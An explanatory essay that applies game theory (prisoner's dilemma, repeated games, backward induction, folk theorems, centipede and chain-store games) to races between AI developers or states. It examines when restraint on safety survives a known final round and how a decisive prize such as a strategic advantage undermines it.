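# Endgame unraveling in technology races that end with a decisive prize

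## Restraint in a technology race as a repeated game

In a technology race, rivals compete to develop a capability, and the largest reward goes to whoever develops it first. The rivals may be companies, such as developers of advanced AI, or states, such as the United States and China. Each can usually go faster by spending less on testing and safeguards, and each knows that the other can do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a standard way to analyze when such rivals will hold back. Whether they do depends largely on whether they expect to deal with each other again.

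The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating today would destroy chances for future agreement that are worth more than the gain from cheating. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Nobel Prize's survey of the two economists' prizewinning work, includes this passage. Rivals who will deal with each other for a long time can therefore restrain themselves without a treaty or a court.

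According to the unraveling argument, restraint fails when the race has a last round. Suppose two AI developers know that their race will last ten rounds, and that whoever leads at the end will win a prize large enough to settle their rivalry for good. In the tenth round neither has any future dealings to protect, so each cuts safety and goes as fast as it can. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they know that holding back then won't earn restraint in the tenth, and they race in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, then the seventh, and so on back to the first, so the developers never get the slow, careful race they would both have preferred. The argument is much older than the worry about AI, and philosophers still dispute it. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends a version of it but reports the critics' main doubt, which is that players who have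 cooperated so far might not expect each other to stop.

### One round of the race

In each round, the two developers choose at the same time whether to restrain (develop slowly and safely) or race (develop fast, with less care for safety). Each then sees what the other chose. The running example uses the following payoffs, with the row developer's payoff first in each cell.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
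|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs measure everything a player cares about, including any concern for the public or for the rival. A developer's conscience would change the payoffs, so it can't be counted again as a separate reason for restraint.

If the rival restrains, racing earns 5 and restraining earns 3. If the rival races, racing earns 1 and restraining earns nothing. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. But if both developers race, each earns 1, whereas each would have earned 3 if both had restrained.

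Any game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they are bank robbers held in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Textbooks call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies these terms to AI companies, and counts a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. A company can show this kind of restraint and stay in the race, competing hard on research.

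Askell and colleagues also ask how much trust a company needs before cooperating makes sense. In the running example, if the rival restrains with probability *t*, restraining earns the developer 3*t* on average, and racing earns 5*t* + (1 − *t*) = 1 + 4*t*. Racing earns more for every possible *t*, even when the developer is certain that the rival will restrain. So no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile in a single round of this game. Restraint requires either different payoffs or future rounds.

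An AI race may not have these payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use almost the same table, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, to represent how advocates of racing see the world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they reject the advocates' view because they think racing is much more dangerous to the racer than advocates believe.

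A small change in the order of the payoffs produces a different game, called a stag hunt. In the Nobel Prize survey's example about war and peace, mutual peace is worth 4 to each country, a lone attacker gets 3, mutual war is worth 2 to each, and the victim of a lone attack gets nothing. A country that expects peace does best to keep it, and only a country that expects war has reason to fight, so the danger comes from distrust. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which suggests that much may depend on how one describes the choice. The unraveling argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma.

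### Equilibrium, and threats worth carrying out

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A single round of the running example has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both developers race. In every other cell of the table, at least one developer would gain by switching.

In a game with many rounds, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies what to do in each round after everything that might have happened so far. Such plans can contain threats, and a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives the well-known example of a chain store that operates in a series of towns. In each town, a competitor decides whether to enter the market. The store earns less by fighting a newcomer than by sharing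 the market with it. Suppose the store plans to fight every newcomer, and every competitor plans to stay away. Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium, but only because no competitor ever tests the threat. If a competitor did enter in the last town, the store would have nothing to gain from fighting.

Reinhard Selten's 1965 concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such cases. It requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points they never expect to reach. So a threat counts only if the player who made it would want to carry it out when the time came.

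Threats in an AI race can fail this test too. A state might threaten to bomb a rival's data centers if the rival races. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed opponent over an activity that looks harmless. They add that either country might run the risk if it saw the other about to gain a decisive advantage. A threat that isn't believable early in a race can therefore become believable later.

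### How repetition supports restraint

The most useful threat in a repeated race is to stop showing restraint, which does less harm to the developer that carries it out. Suppose the race has no last round and both developers follow a strategy known as grim trigger, showing restraint until the rival races once and then racing forever. A developer that races first gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2.

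Whether the later losses outweigh the gain depends on how much the developer cares about the future. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round away counts for δ times its face value, a payoff two rounds away for δ² times, and so on. Restraining forever is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

and racing now, followed by endless retaliation, is worth

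5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Restraint is worth at least as much as racing whenever δ is ½ or more. A patient developer with δ = 0.9 values restraint at 30 and racing at 14, so it restrains. For an impatient developer with δ = 0.3, the values are about 4.3 and about 5.4, so it races.

This threat passes Selten's test. Once someone has raced, each developer expects the other to keep racing. Against a rival who always races, a developer gets 1 by racing and nothing by restraining, so carrying out the punishment is the best choice and takes no resolve.

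According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. They can sustain restraint in every round, but also considerable mutual harm. Racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the developers are, since neither gains by restraining alone, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

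Restraint can break down again if future rounds become fewer or matter less to the players. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, names two conditions under which the bad outcome of the single round returns. Either the game has a finite length that is common knowledge, or it is open-ended and the players discount the future heavily. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit.) The Nobel Prize survey lists more obstacles to sustaining cooperation, including a short horizon, many players, and delay in seeing what others have done. Delay is a particular worry in AI. In the running example, each developer sees the other's choice after every round, but Askell and colleagues point out that in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop responsibly. Real restraint also comes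 in degrees, and a company may cut safety without fully intending to.

Schelling also suggested that people who face one large bargain, with no prospect of another, divide it into pieces, so that each piece gives both sides a reason to behave well in the one before. One example in the survey is the black hamlet, a reef fish that produces both eggs and sperm. A mating pair takes turns, each laying some eggs for the other to fertilize. Eggs take more energy to produce than sperm, so if a fish laid all its eggs at once, its partner might leave to fertilize another fish's. Holding some back gives the partner a reason to stay. Two states could in principle divide a pause in AI development the same way, each taking a small step and then waiting for the other, though there would be no later step to motivate the last one.

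### Endings, known endings and prizes

In the running example, whoever is ahead when the race ends collects a prize, V, and rivals who are level split it. In the simplest version, only the last round decides who is ahead, so a developer that races alone in that round wins the whole prize. In the version with a carried lead, progress accumulates, so one round of racing alone still counts at the finish.

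Over ten rounds, ignoring discounting, two developers who always restrain earn 30 + V/2 each, while two who always race earn 10 + V/2 each. They finish level in both cases, so the prize adds the same amount to each payoff. Two developers who could bind themselves would therefore choose restraint however large V is. The difficulty is that each would prefer to race while the other restrains.

Discussions of AI races tend to conflate three facts about a game that play different roles in the argument: it ends, the players know when it ends, and it ends with a decisive prize.

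Almost every rivalry ends eventually, since companies fail and states collapse. Restraint is still possible, because rivals who think another round is likely have something to lose by racing in this one.

A known end is much more damaging. Suppose two suppliers share a contract that expires after ten annual deliveries. Both know which round is last, so they can reason backward from it. With the payoffs in the table, that is enough to produce unraveling even without a prize (V = 0).

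A race can end with a very large prize without anyone knowing when it will end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies such a race. Each round carries a prize of 4, and the finish carries a prize of 100. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps a round and safe development 1 step, and leads carry over between rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models into a race with the same stopping rule. Unsafe development is again the dominant choice within each round, but every unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company will lose everything it has earned, including the prize.

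The race to AGI, as people usually describe it, is more like these experiments than like the supply contract. It has a huge prize but no known end date. Anyone who applies the unraveling argument to it has to explain why the competitors would know which round is last.

A technology race may have no endpoint. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that much of the discussion of AI races assumes a definitive one, and they called the case for it speculative. As an alternative, they described a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. Companies in such a race still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small, but they also interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues suggested that very fast progress could make responsible development more like a game played once, because regulators, courts and others would have too little time to respond.

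### What "decisive" means

In the AI debate, the prize is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He uses it to mean a lead, in technology and in other respects, so great that its holder could achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it essential that the holder can take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds the condition that the leader can keep the advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power.

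How demanding this standard is depends on the rivals, but it is always high. A technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, according to the same entry. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy but has no hope of ruling it if the enemy can strike back.

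Believers in such an advantage usually expect AI to speed up its own development, so that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. *The three main doctrines* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Such beliefs have reached policy. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also cite skeptics who think that countermeasures or espionage would keep any lead from lasting.

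The prize can also be large without being decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the size of the winner's advantage as a number W between 0 and 1. A player who wins safely gets 1, and a player who loses safely gets 1 − W. The loser gets nothing when W = 1 but gets 0.8 when W = 0.2, a disappointing result that a country or a company could accept.

In the running example, a decisive advantage makes V very large compared with the 3 or 5 that a player can get in a single round. It also ends the game, since a rival under the winner's control can no longer retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on a similar idea when they say that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and that they cannot see what besides a decisive advantage could provide one for AGI. Without such an advantage, they note, the losers may eventually catch up, and the winner would then have to deal with them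 again.

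## Reasoning backward from a known last round

Suppose the two developers in the running example will play exactly three rounds, with no prize at the end (V = 0), and then never deal with each other again. Both know that round 3 is the last, and each wants to maximize the sum of its three payoffs.

### Three rounds, and then any number

By round 3, neither developer can change its payoffs from the first two rounds. Only one ordinary prisoner's dilemma remains, so both race, whatever happened earlier, and each gets 1.

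So in round 2, each developer expects a payoff of 1 from round 3 regardless of what it does now. Adding that 1 to every round 2 payoff gives the totals for the last two rounds.

| | Rival restrains in round 2 | Rival races in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains in round 2** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Developer races in round 2** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

In round 2, racing is still better by 2 against a rival that restrains and by 1 against a rival that races, so both developers race. In round 1, each expects 2 from the rest of the race, and adding 2 to every payoff again leaves the comparison unchanged. Both therefore race from the start and earn 3 each, whereas restraint throughout would have earned them 9 each.

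The same step works for a race of any length. Suppose both developers will race in each of the last *k* rounds, whatever has happened before. Those rounds are then worth *k* to each developer, regardless of what they do in the round just before. Adding *k* to every cell of that round's payoff table leaves the advantage of racing at 2 or 1, so both race in that round too, and therefore in each of the last *k* + 1 rounds. Both race in the final round, which gives *k* = 1, and repeating the step extends the result back to the first round.

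So racing in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Nor can an empty threat like the chain store's sustain restraint in some other Nash equilibrium. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of the finitely repeated dilemma leads to racing in every round. If an equilibrium did include restraint, there would be a last round in which some developer restrained. That developer could instead race in that round and all the later ones. It would gain 1 or 2 at once and lose nothing afterward, because its rival was going to race in those later rounds anyway, and a developer that races always gets at least 1.

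R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the argument in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* but didn't expect sensible people to follow it. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, calls their view that reasonable people will cooperate if the game is repeated the "Luce and Raiffa conjecture".

### The chain store and the centipede

Two later games made the conflict between the proof and common sense much sharper. One is Selten's chain-store game of 1978. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives its payoffs. A chain store faces one possible competitor in each of 20 towns, and the competitors choose in turn whether to enter. A competitor that stays out gets 1, and the store gets 5. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market, so that each gets 2, or fight, so that each gets 0.

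In the twentieth town the store has nobody left to frighten, so it shares, and the competitor enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore deters no one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The store collects 2 in each of the 20 towns, for a total of 40. If it could frighten off the first 17 competitors, collecting 5 in each of those towns, and share with the last three, it would collect 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. According to Rosenthal, Selten's point was that intuition favors the threat, at least until late in the game.

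The other game is Rosenthal's own, which game theorists now call the centipede. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. The following payoffs come from Robert Aumann's 1998 note on the game, which is shortened here to six moves.

| Who stops the game | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann, at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
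| Bob, at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Ann, at move 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Bob, at move 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody | 8 | 7 |

Both players do well if the game continues for a while, but each would rather stop it than have the other stop it at the next move. At move 6, Bob stops because he prefers 8 to 7. Ann foresees this at move 5, so she stops there to get 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so Ann stops at move 1 and takes 2, although she would have received 8 if neither player had stopped. Stopping gains a player only 1 at each move, which is why so many people find the conclusion hard to accept.

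### A known end

The proof for the race uses four premises. A last round exists, and its date is common knowledge. Each round, taken by itself, has only one equilibrium. The developers maximize their payoffs exactly. Their rationality is common knowledge and remains so even after an unexpected move.

Reasoning backward requires players to treat the last round as known, but the economist Ariel Rubinstein argued in 1991 that people generally perceive a repeated game as endless, even when its length is fixed, short and known. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, find the reasons for this "difficult to fathom". They think it curious to suppose that otherwise rational players would treat twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as infinitely many. They add that players typically behave differently near the end, which the endless model gives little reason to expect.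 Rosenthal took a middle position. He expected a firm in the early years of a long price war to act much the same whether the war had a distant end or none.

Rubinstein's objection concerns players who know the date of the last round and disregard it. Technology rivals seldom know that date, which changes the calculation in a different way.

### A round with a second equilibrium

Reasoning back from the last round to the one before works because the last round can end in only one way. If it could end well or badly, the developers could make the good ending depend on what they had done earlier.

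Suppose each developer has a third option, to open its sites to joint inspectors. Inspection works only if both developers open their sites. A developer that opens its sites alone gives away its secrets and gets nothing, and its rival gets 1 whether it restrains or races.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races | Rival opens sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
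| **Developer opens sites** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Mutual inspection is now one too, because a developer that abandons it alone drops from 2.5 to 1. Mutual restraint gives each developer 3, more than either of these, but it still isn't an equilibrium of a single round.

Now suppose the race lasts three rounds and both developers plan to restrain in round 1. If both do, they open their sites in rounds 2 and 3. If either does not, they race in those rounds. A developer that follows the plan earns 3 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 8, while one that races in round 1 earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. A developer therefore does better by restraining in round 1, even though both know when the race will end. The plan also passes Selten's test, because opening the sites (the reward) and racing (the punishment) are both equilibria of the rounds in which they occur. Over ten rounds, the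 developers can restrain for eight and open their sites for the last two, which earns them 29 each. Opening their sites in every round would earn them 25 each, and racing in every round would earn them 10.

Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result that, under weak conditions, the folk theorem also holds as closely as one likes in a game with a known end, provided the game is long enough. The main condition, as the 1998 synthesis states it, is that the single round has, for each player, two equilibria that the player values differently. Otherwise the other players have nothing to promise or threaten that player with at the end.

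Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that players can sustain cooperation before a known last round even if only one of them has two single-round equilibria with different payoffs, as long as the others can follow in a chain. Once later rounds can be used to reward or punish the first player, that player will accept a short-term loss to reward or punish a second, and so on. In the plain prisoner's dilemma the chain can't start, because racing is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, which leaves only one equilibrium.

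Benoît and Krishna later raised a problem with their own solution. Suppose one developer races in round 1 of the inspection example. Under the plan, both must then race for two rounds and earn 2 each, but they could earn 5 each by forgiving the breach and opening their sites. A developer that counts on forgiveness will race in round 1, expecting 5 + 5 = 10 instead of the 8 it gets by following the plan. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, looked for equilibria that survive this kind of renegotiation. They found that in long games the remaining payoffs shrink either to a single point or to a connected set of outcomes in which neither player can gain unless the other loses.

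In the inspection example, only one outcome remains, in which the developers open their sites in every round and earn 25 over ten rounds. They lose the extra value of restraint but don't go back to racing. To earn more, they would need a punishment that the injured developer would want to carry out, such as an ending that favors it over the one that cheated.

Whether a real race has a second equilibrium depends on its payoffs. If adopting safe practices is a stag hunt, as *GT-HarmBench* assumes, the race has a second equilibrium in every round, including the last. A large enough prize could remove that equilibrium by making it worthwhile to break away from inspection and win.

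### Players who settle for nearly the best

If two developers both follow grim trigger in a race of 100 rounds, each earns 300. Either could earn at most 302 against the other, by showing restraint for 99 rounds and racing in the last. The unraveling starts from this gain of 2, or 0.02 a round, so a developer that doesn't care about a gain that small has no reason to start it.

Roy Radner used this idea to prove a theorem about cartels, groups of firms that keep prices high by limiting output. His 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* assumes that each firm is satisfied with earning almost as much as its best response would. Under this assumption, a cartel of any given duration is possible if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, but every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition if there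 are many firms and the industry's life is short.

An obvious objection is that 0.02 sounds small only because it is an average. Benoît and Krishna (1998) point out that in a long game, a player whose average payoff is close to the best it could get may still give up a large total. They also see a problem with requiring the total loss to be small, because a loss that is small relative to the whole game may be large relative to the rest of the game. In round 100, for example, a developer that restrains gets 3 when it could get 5.

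This complaint is much weaker if restraint comes in degrees. Benoît and Krishna also prove a theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos (1988) about games with a continuous range of choices and a single-round equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than necessary. In a long game of this kind, the folk theorem holds again if players tolerate even a tiny total loss.

Suppose each developer in the running example can choose a degree of restraint *x* between 0 (racing) and 1 (full restraint), with payoffs changing in proportion. If both choose *x*, each gets 1 + 3*x* − *x*². A developer that races outright against a rival at *x* gets 1 + 4*x*, so the temptation to race is *x* + *x*². For small *x*, this is about a third of what each developer gains when both hold back.

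Suppose the developers will overlook a gain of 0.11, but only in the last round. They can then hold *x* = 0.1 in that round, which earns them 1.29 each instead of 1. A developer that cheats in the round before will lose that extra 0.29, so it can resist a temptation of up to 0.29, which supports more restraint. The extra payoffs accumulate quickly as one works backward.

| Round | Degree of restraint | Payoff to each |
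|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| Second to last | 0.23 | 1.65 |
| Third to last | 0.59 | 2.42 |
| Fourth to last and all earlier rounds | 1 | 3 |

When the tolerance is cut to 0.001, full restraint still holds until the last seven rounds. It collapses completely only when the tolerance is exactly zero. Backward reasoning can therefore support restraint here as well as undermine it, and a very small change in tolerance can decide which. However, the developers need to see small differences in each other's restraint, which is hard with AI safety work. A large prize at the end would also make even a small last-minute cheat hard to overlook.

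*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman 1985) keeps the assumption that players maximize exactly but limits how complex their strategies can be, though the limit may be very large. Neyman's later survey measures a strategy's complexity by the number of internal states in the smallest machine that could carry it out. Each state fixes a choice, and the machine moves between states according to what the rival does. Grim trigger needs two states, one for restraint and one for punishment.

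Cheating only in round 100 takes many more states. While its rival restrains, the machine receives the same input every round, so it can count rounds only by moving to a new state each time. It therefore needs 100 states to race for the first time in round 100. A machine with 99 states can first race in round 99 at the latest. Against grim trigger, that earns it 5 + 1 in the last two rounds, the same total as the 3 + 3 it would get by restraining. If neither developer has more than 99 states, grim trigger on both sides is an equilibrium, and they restrain to the end.

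Neyman's theorem covers both machines too small to count the rounds and machines with far more states than there are rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the race has *T* rounds, *T* is large enough, and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, then some equilibrium gives payoffs within 1/*k* of full cooperation. The larger machines could count the rounds, so the agreed pattern of play has to be complicated enough that following it leaves them too few states to do so.

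The result fails for players with enough capacity. If each machine's size grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as with no size limit. The required size rises quickly, which leaves room for cooperation in a long race. There is little room for it in a race of five or ten rounds, where a company or a government can write down what it will do in every case.

Rosenthal preferred not to assume that players can count on each other to choose well. He proposed treating the other player's moves as a gamble, with odds that depend on how much payoff a mistake would lose. In his illustration, each player picks the better of two moves with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in payoff. At the last move of his centipede, the difference is 1, so the player continues by mistake 10 percent of the time. That makes continuing slightly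 less bad for the player one move earlier, who compares 8 with 7.3 and continues 22 percent of the time. One move before that, the player continues about 36 percent of the time. The chance of continuing keeps rising at earlier moves and reaches 100 percent before the analysis gets back to the first move.

Random mistakes of this kind don't give developers a reason for restraint in the running example. A player who continues in the centipede game can gain from the other player's next mistake, but a developer in the race gains from its rival's mistakes whether or not it restrains itself, and it gains more if it races. A mistake-prone rival is a reason for restraint only if restraint now makes the rival more likely to restrain itself later.

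### What to believe after a surprise

The premise about rationality has caused the longest argument. In the three-round race, a developer races in round 3 because it is rational. To race in round 2, it must also expect its rival to be rational in round 3. To race in round 1, it must expect its rival to expect the same of it. Ten rounds require nine layers of such expectations, whereas common knowledge requires infinitely many. Cristina Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that backward induction doesn't need common knowledge, and that assuming common knowledge can make the theory of the game inconsistent at some point in play.

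The trouble starts when a player makes a move that the theory rules out. If Ann lets the centipede continue at move 1, Bob might doubt that she is rational, that she believes he is rational, or that she believes that he believes she is (Broome and Rabinowicz 1999, *Backwards induction in the centipede game*). Any of these doubts would break the chain of expectations, and Ann's reason for stopping at move 1 depended on the chain holding after she had continued. Rosenthal had already noticed the problem in 1981, and thought it hopeless to say what a player should do after such a move without information that the model leaves out. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, made it a central topic in philosophy.

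To illustrate the critics' point, suppose Ann and Bob run the two developers in the three-round race. Both are rational, each believes that the other is, and so on at every level. Bob expects Ann to race in round 1, so he races, but she restrains. Surprised, he guesses that she will restrain again in round 2 and then copy his round 2 move in round 3. If he is right, restraining in round 2 and racing in round 3 earns him 3 + 5 = 8, while racing in both rounds earns him 5 + 1 = 6, so he restrains in round 2.

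Ann foresaw all this, and her restraint in round 1 was rational because of what it led Bob to believe. She races in round 2, both race in round 3, and she finishes with 0 + 5 + 1 = 6, twice what she would have earned if both had raced throughout. Shared belief in rationality at the start therefore does not force developers to race in every round. The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation, and he later described this claim as generally accepted.

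Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, shows that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in any game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, confirmed the theorem by proving it again in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

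Critics concentrated on what Aumann meant by rationality. His 1995 theorem requires that each player *would* choose rationally at every point in the game, including points the player knows the game will never reach. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) showed that for the centipede it is enough to assume common knowledge, at the start, that the players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Suppose the last move the game could reach under this assumption is Ann's, at move 5. At move 4, Bob knows that Ann will stop next and leave him with 5. He could have stopped and taken 6, so letting the game continue was not rational. The same argument rules out every last move except the first, so Ann stops at once.

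The developers choose at the same time, so Aumann's theorem doesn't directly cover the race, but the reasoning of his 1998 proof carries over. In the last round in which either developer could restrain, a developer that restrains knows that both will race from then on, and it would have done better by racing one round sooner. So neither developer restrains in any round.

Ann's trick on Bob is compatible with Aumann's theorem because the theorem requires *knowledge*, and Aumann warns that a belief held with probability 1 is not enough. Nobody can know something false, so no one in his setting is ever surprised, whereas Bob wrongly believed that Ann would race in round 1. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, similarly concluded that Aumann's theorem and an opposing one by Robert Stalnaker are each correct under their own assumptions, and that they differ over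 how to read the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, list many other results on the subject that appear to contradict each other.

For rival developers, belief is a more realistic assumption than knowledge, since no company or government can rule out every surprise from a competitor. But Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, work in Aumann's framework and find that unraveling requires each player to know only that the players will be rational at later moves. If Bob had treated Ann's restraint as a slip and still expected her to act rationally from then on, he would have raced in round 2, and she would have had no reason to hold back in round 1.

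The critics have therefore shown that rational developers need not race from the start, which is weaker than showing that they should hold back. Ann held back because she was confident that Bob would misread her. If she had guessed differently about Bob, racing would have been just as rational.

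## What a decisive prize adds to a last round

Restraint unravels from a known last round even if the race ends without a prize. But the ways to prevent this, such as overlooking a small gain or falling back on joint inspection, work only if little is at stake at the end. A decisive prize puts a great deal at stake. It can also take away the loser's power to retaliate, make early racing an advantage at the finish, and let developers bring the finish closer.

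### A larger temptation at the end

If only the last round decides who is ahead, adding the prize to the usual payoffs gives the following table for that round.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3 + V/2, 3 + V/2 | 0, 5 + V |
| **Developer races** | 5 + V, 0 | 1 + V/2, 1 + V/2 |

If its rival restrains, a developer now gains 2 + V/2 from racing, instead of 2. Developers who maximize exactly would have raced for the 2 anyway, so the prize doesn't change their choice in the last round. It doesn't change their choices in earlier rounds either, because both expect to race in the last round and split the prize whatever they do before then.

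The prize matters a great deal for developers who accept a payoff close to the best available. Suppose the race lasts 100 rounds and V = 200. Two developers who restrain throughout earn 400 each, or 4 a round. One that races only in the last round earns 3 × 99 + 205 = 502. It gains 102, or an average of 1.02 a round, compared with 0.02 without the prize. A firm might overlook 0.02, but 1.02 is more than a quarter of what restraint earns per round. The race would have to last 5,100 rounds to reduce the average gain to 0.02.

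Joint inspection is even more fragile. Two developers who open their sites in the last round get 2.5 + V/2 each, while one that races instead gets 1 plus the whole prize, V. Racing is therefore the better choice once V exceeds 3, which is no more than a developer gets from one round of mutual restraint. The last round can then end only in mutual racing, and the unraveling can start again.

### No retaliation after defeat

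Players usually have further dealings after a last round, with each other or with someone else. Two suppliers whose contract expires may bid against each other for the next one, and a supplier that cheated can lose its reputation with other customers. These prospects give players a reason to behave well even in what is formally a last round. A decisive prize removes that reason, because the loser can no longer retaliate anywhere.

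A laggard's threat to race can lose its force well before the race ends. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a leader that pays a laggard to stay out of a technology race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. The bargain unravels from the point where the laggard stops being a threat, even if neither side knows when the last round will be.

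Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its technology with the laggard instead of paying it. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. They find that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

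A rival that can't retaliate afterward also has a strong reason to act beforehand. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to consider sabotage, and even missile strikes on data centers, if an opponent seems about to gain a decisive advantage. This can't happen in the running example, because each developer sees the other's choice only after the round ends. If a rival could detect a final sprint and stop it, the sprinter could no longer count on the extra 102.

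### Leads that last

When progress accumulates, a developer can win the prize by racing alone in any one round. Suppose two developers are level and both expect to race from the next round on. If one races alone now, it moves ahead, and the other never closes the gap because the leader keeps racing too. Developers therefore face the temptation of 2 + V/2 in every round.

Being the only one to hold back becomes equally dangerous. In the three-round race, Ann held back in round 1 so that Bob would misread her. If Bob had ignored this and kept racing, she would have lost 1. With a carried lead and V = 200, she would lose 101, because she would also lose her half of the prize.

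A carried lead can also end a race early. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, study two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. Research costs enough that both firms would lose money if both continued until one succeeded. The firm that starts earlier will be the first to gain enough experience to break even against a competitor, and from then on it will certainly stay in. The other firm would then have to quit, and since it knows this from the beginning, it quits at once, however small the head start.

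This result holds only if the laggard can never take the lead. If the research has two stages, the laggard might finish the first stage sooner, and if firms see each other's efforts only after a delay, it might catch up before the leader responds. Under those conditions, Fudenberg and colleagues find that firms compete hard while they are nearly even, and that the laggard drops out once it is far behind. AI development has both surprise breakthroughs and secrecy, so a small lead probably wouldn't discourage a serious rival. The laggard in the running example has no reason to quit, because it does better by racing than by showing restraint, even when it is sure to lose.

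### A finish that racing brings closer

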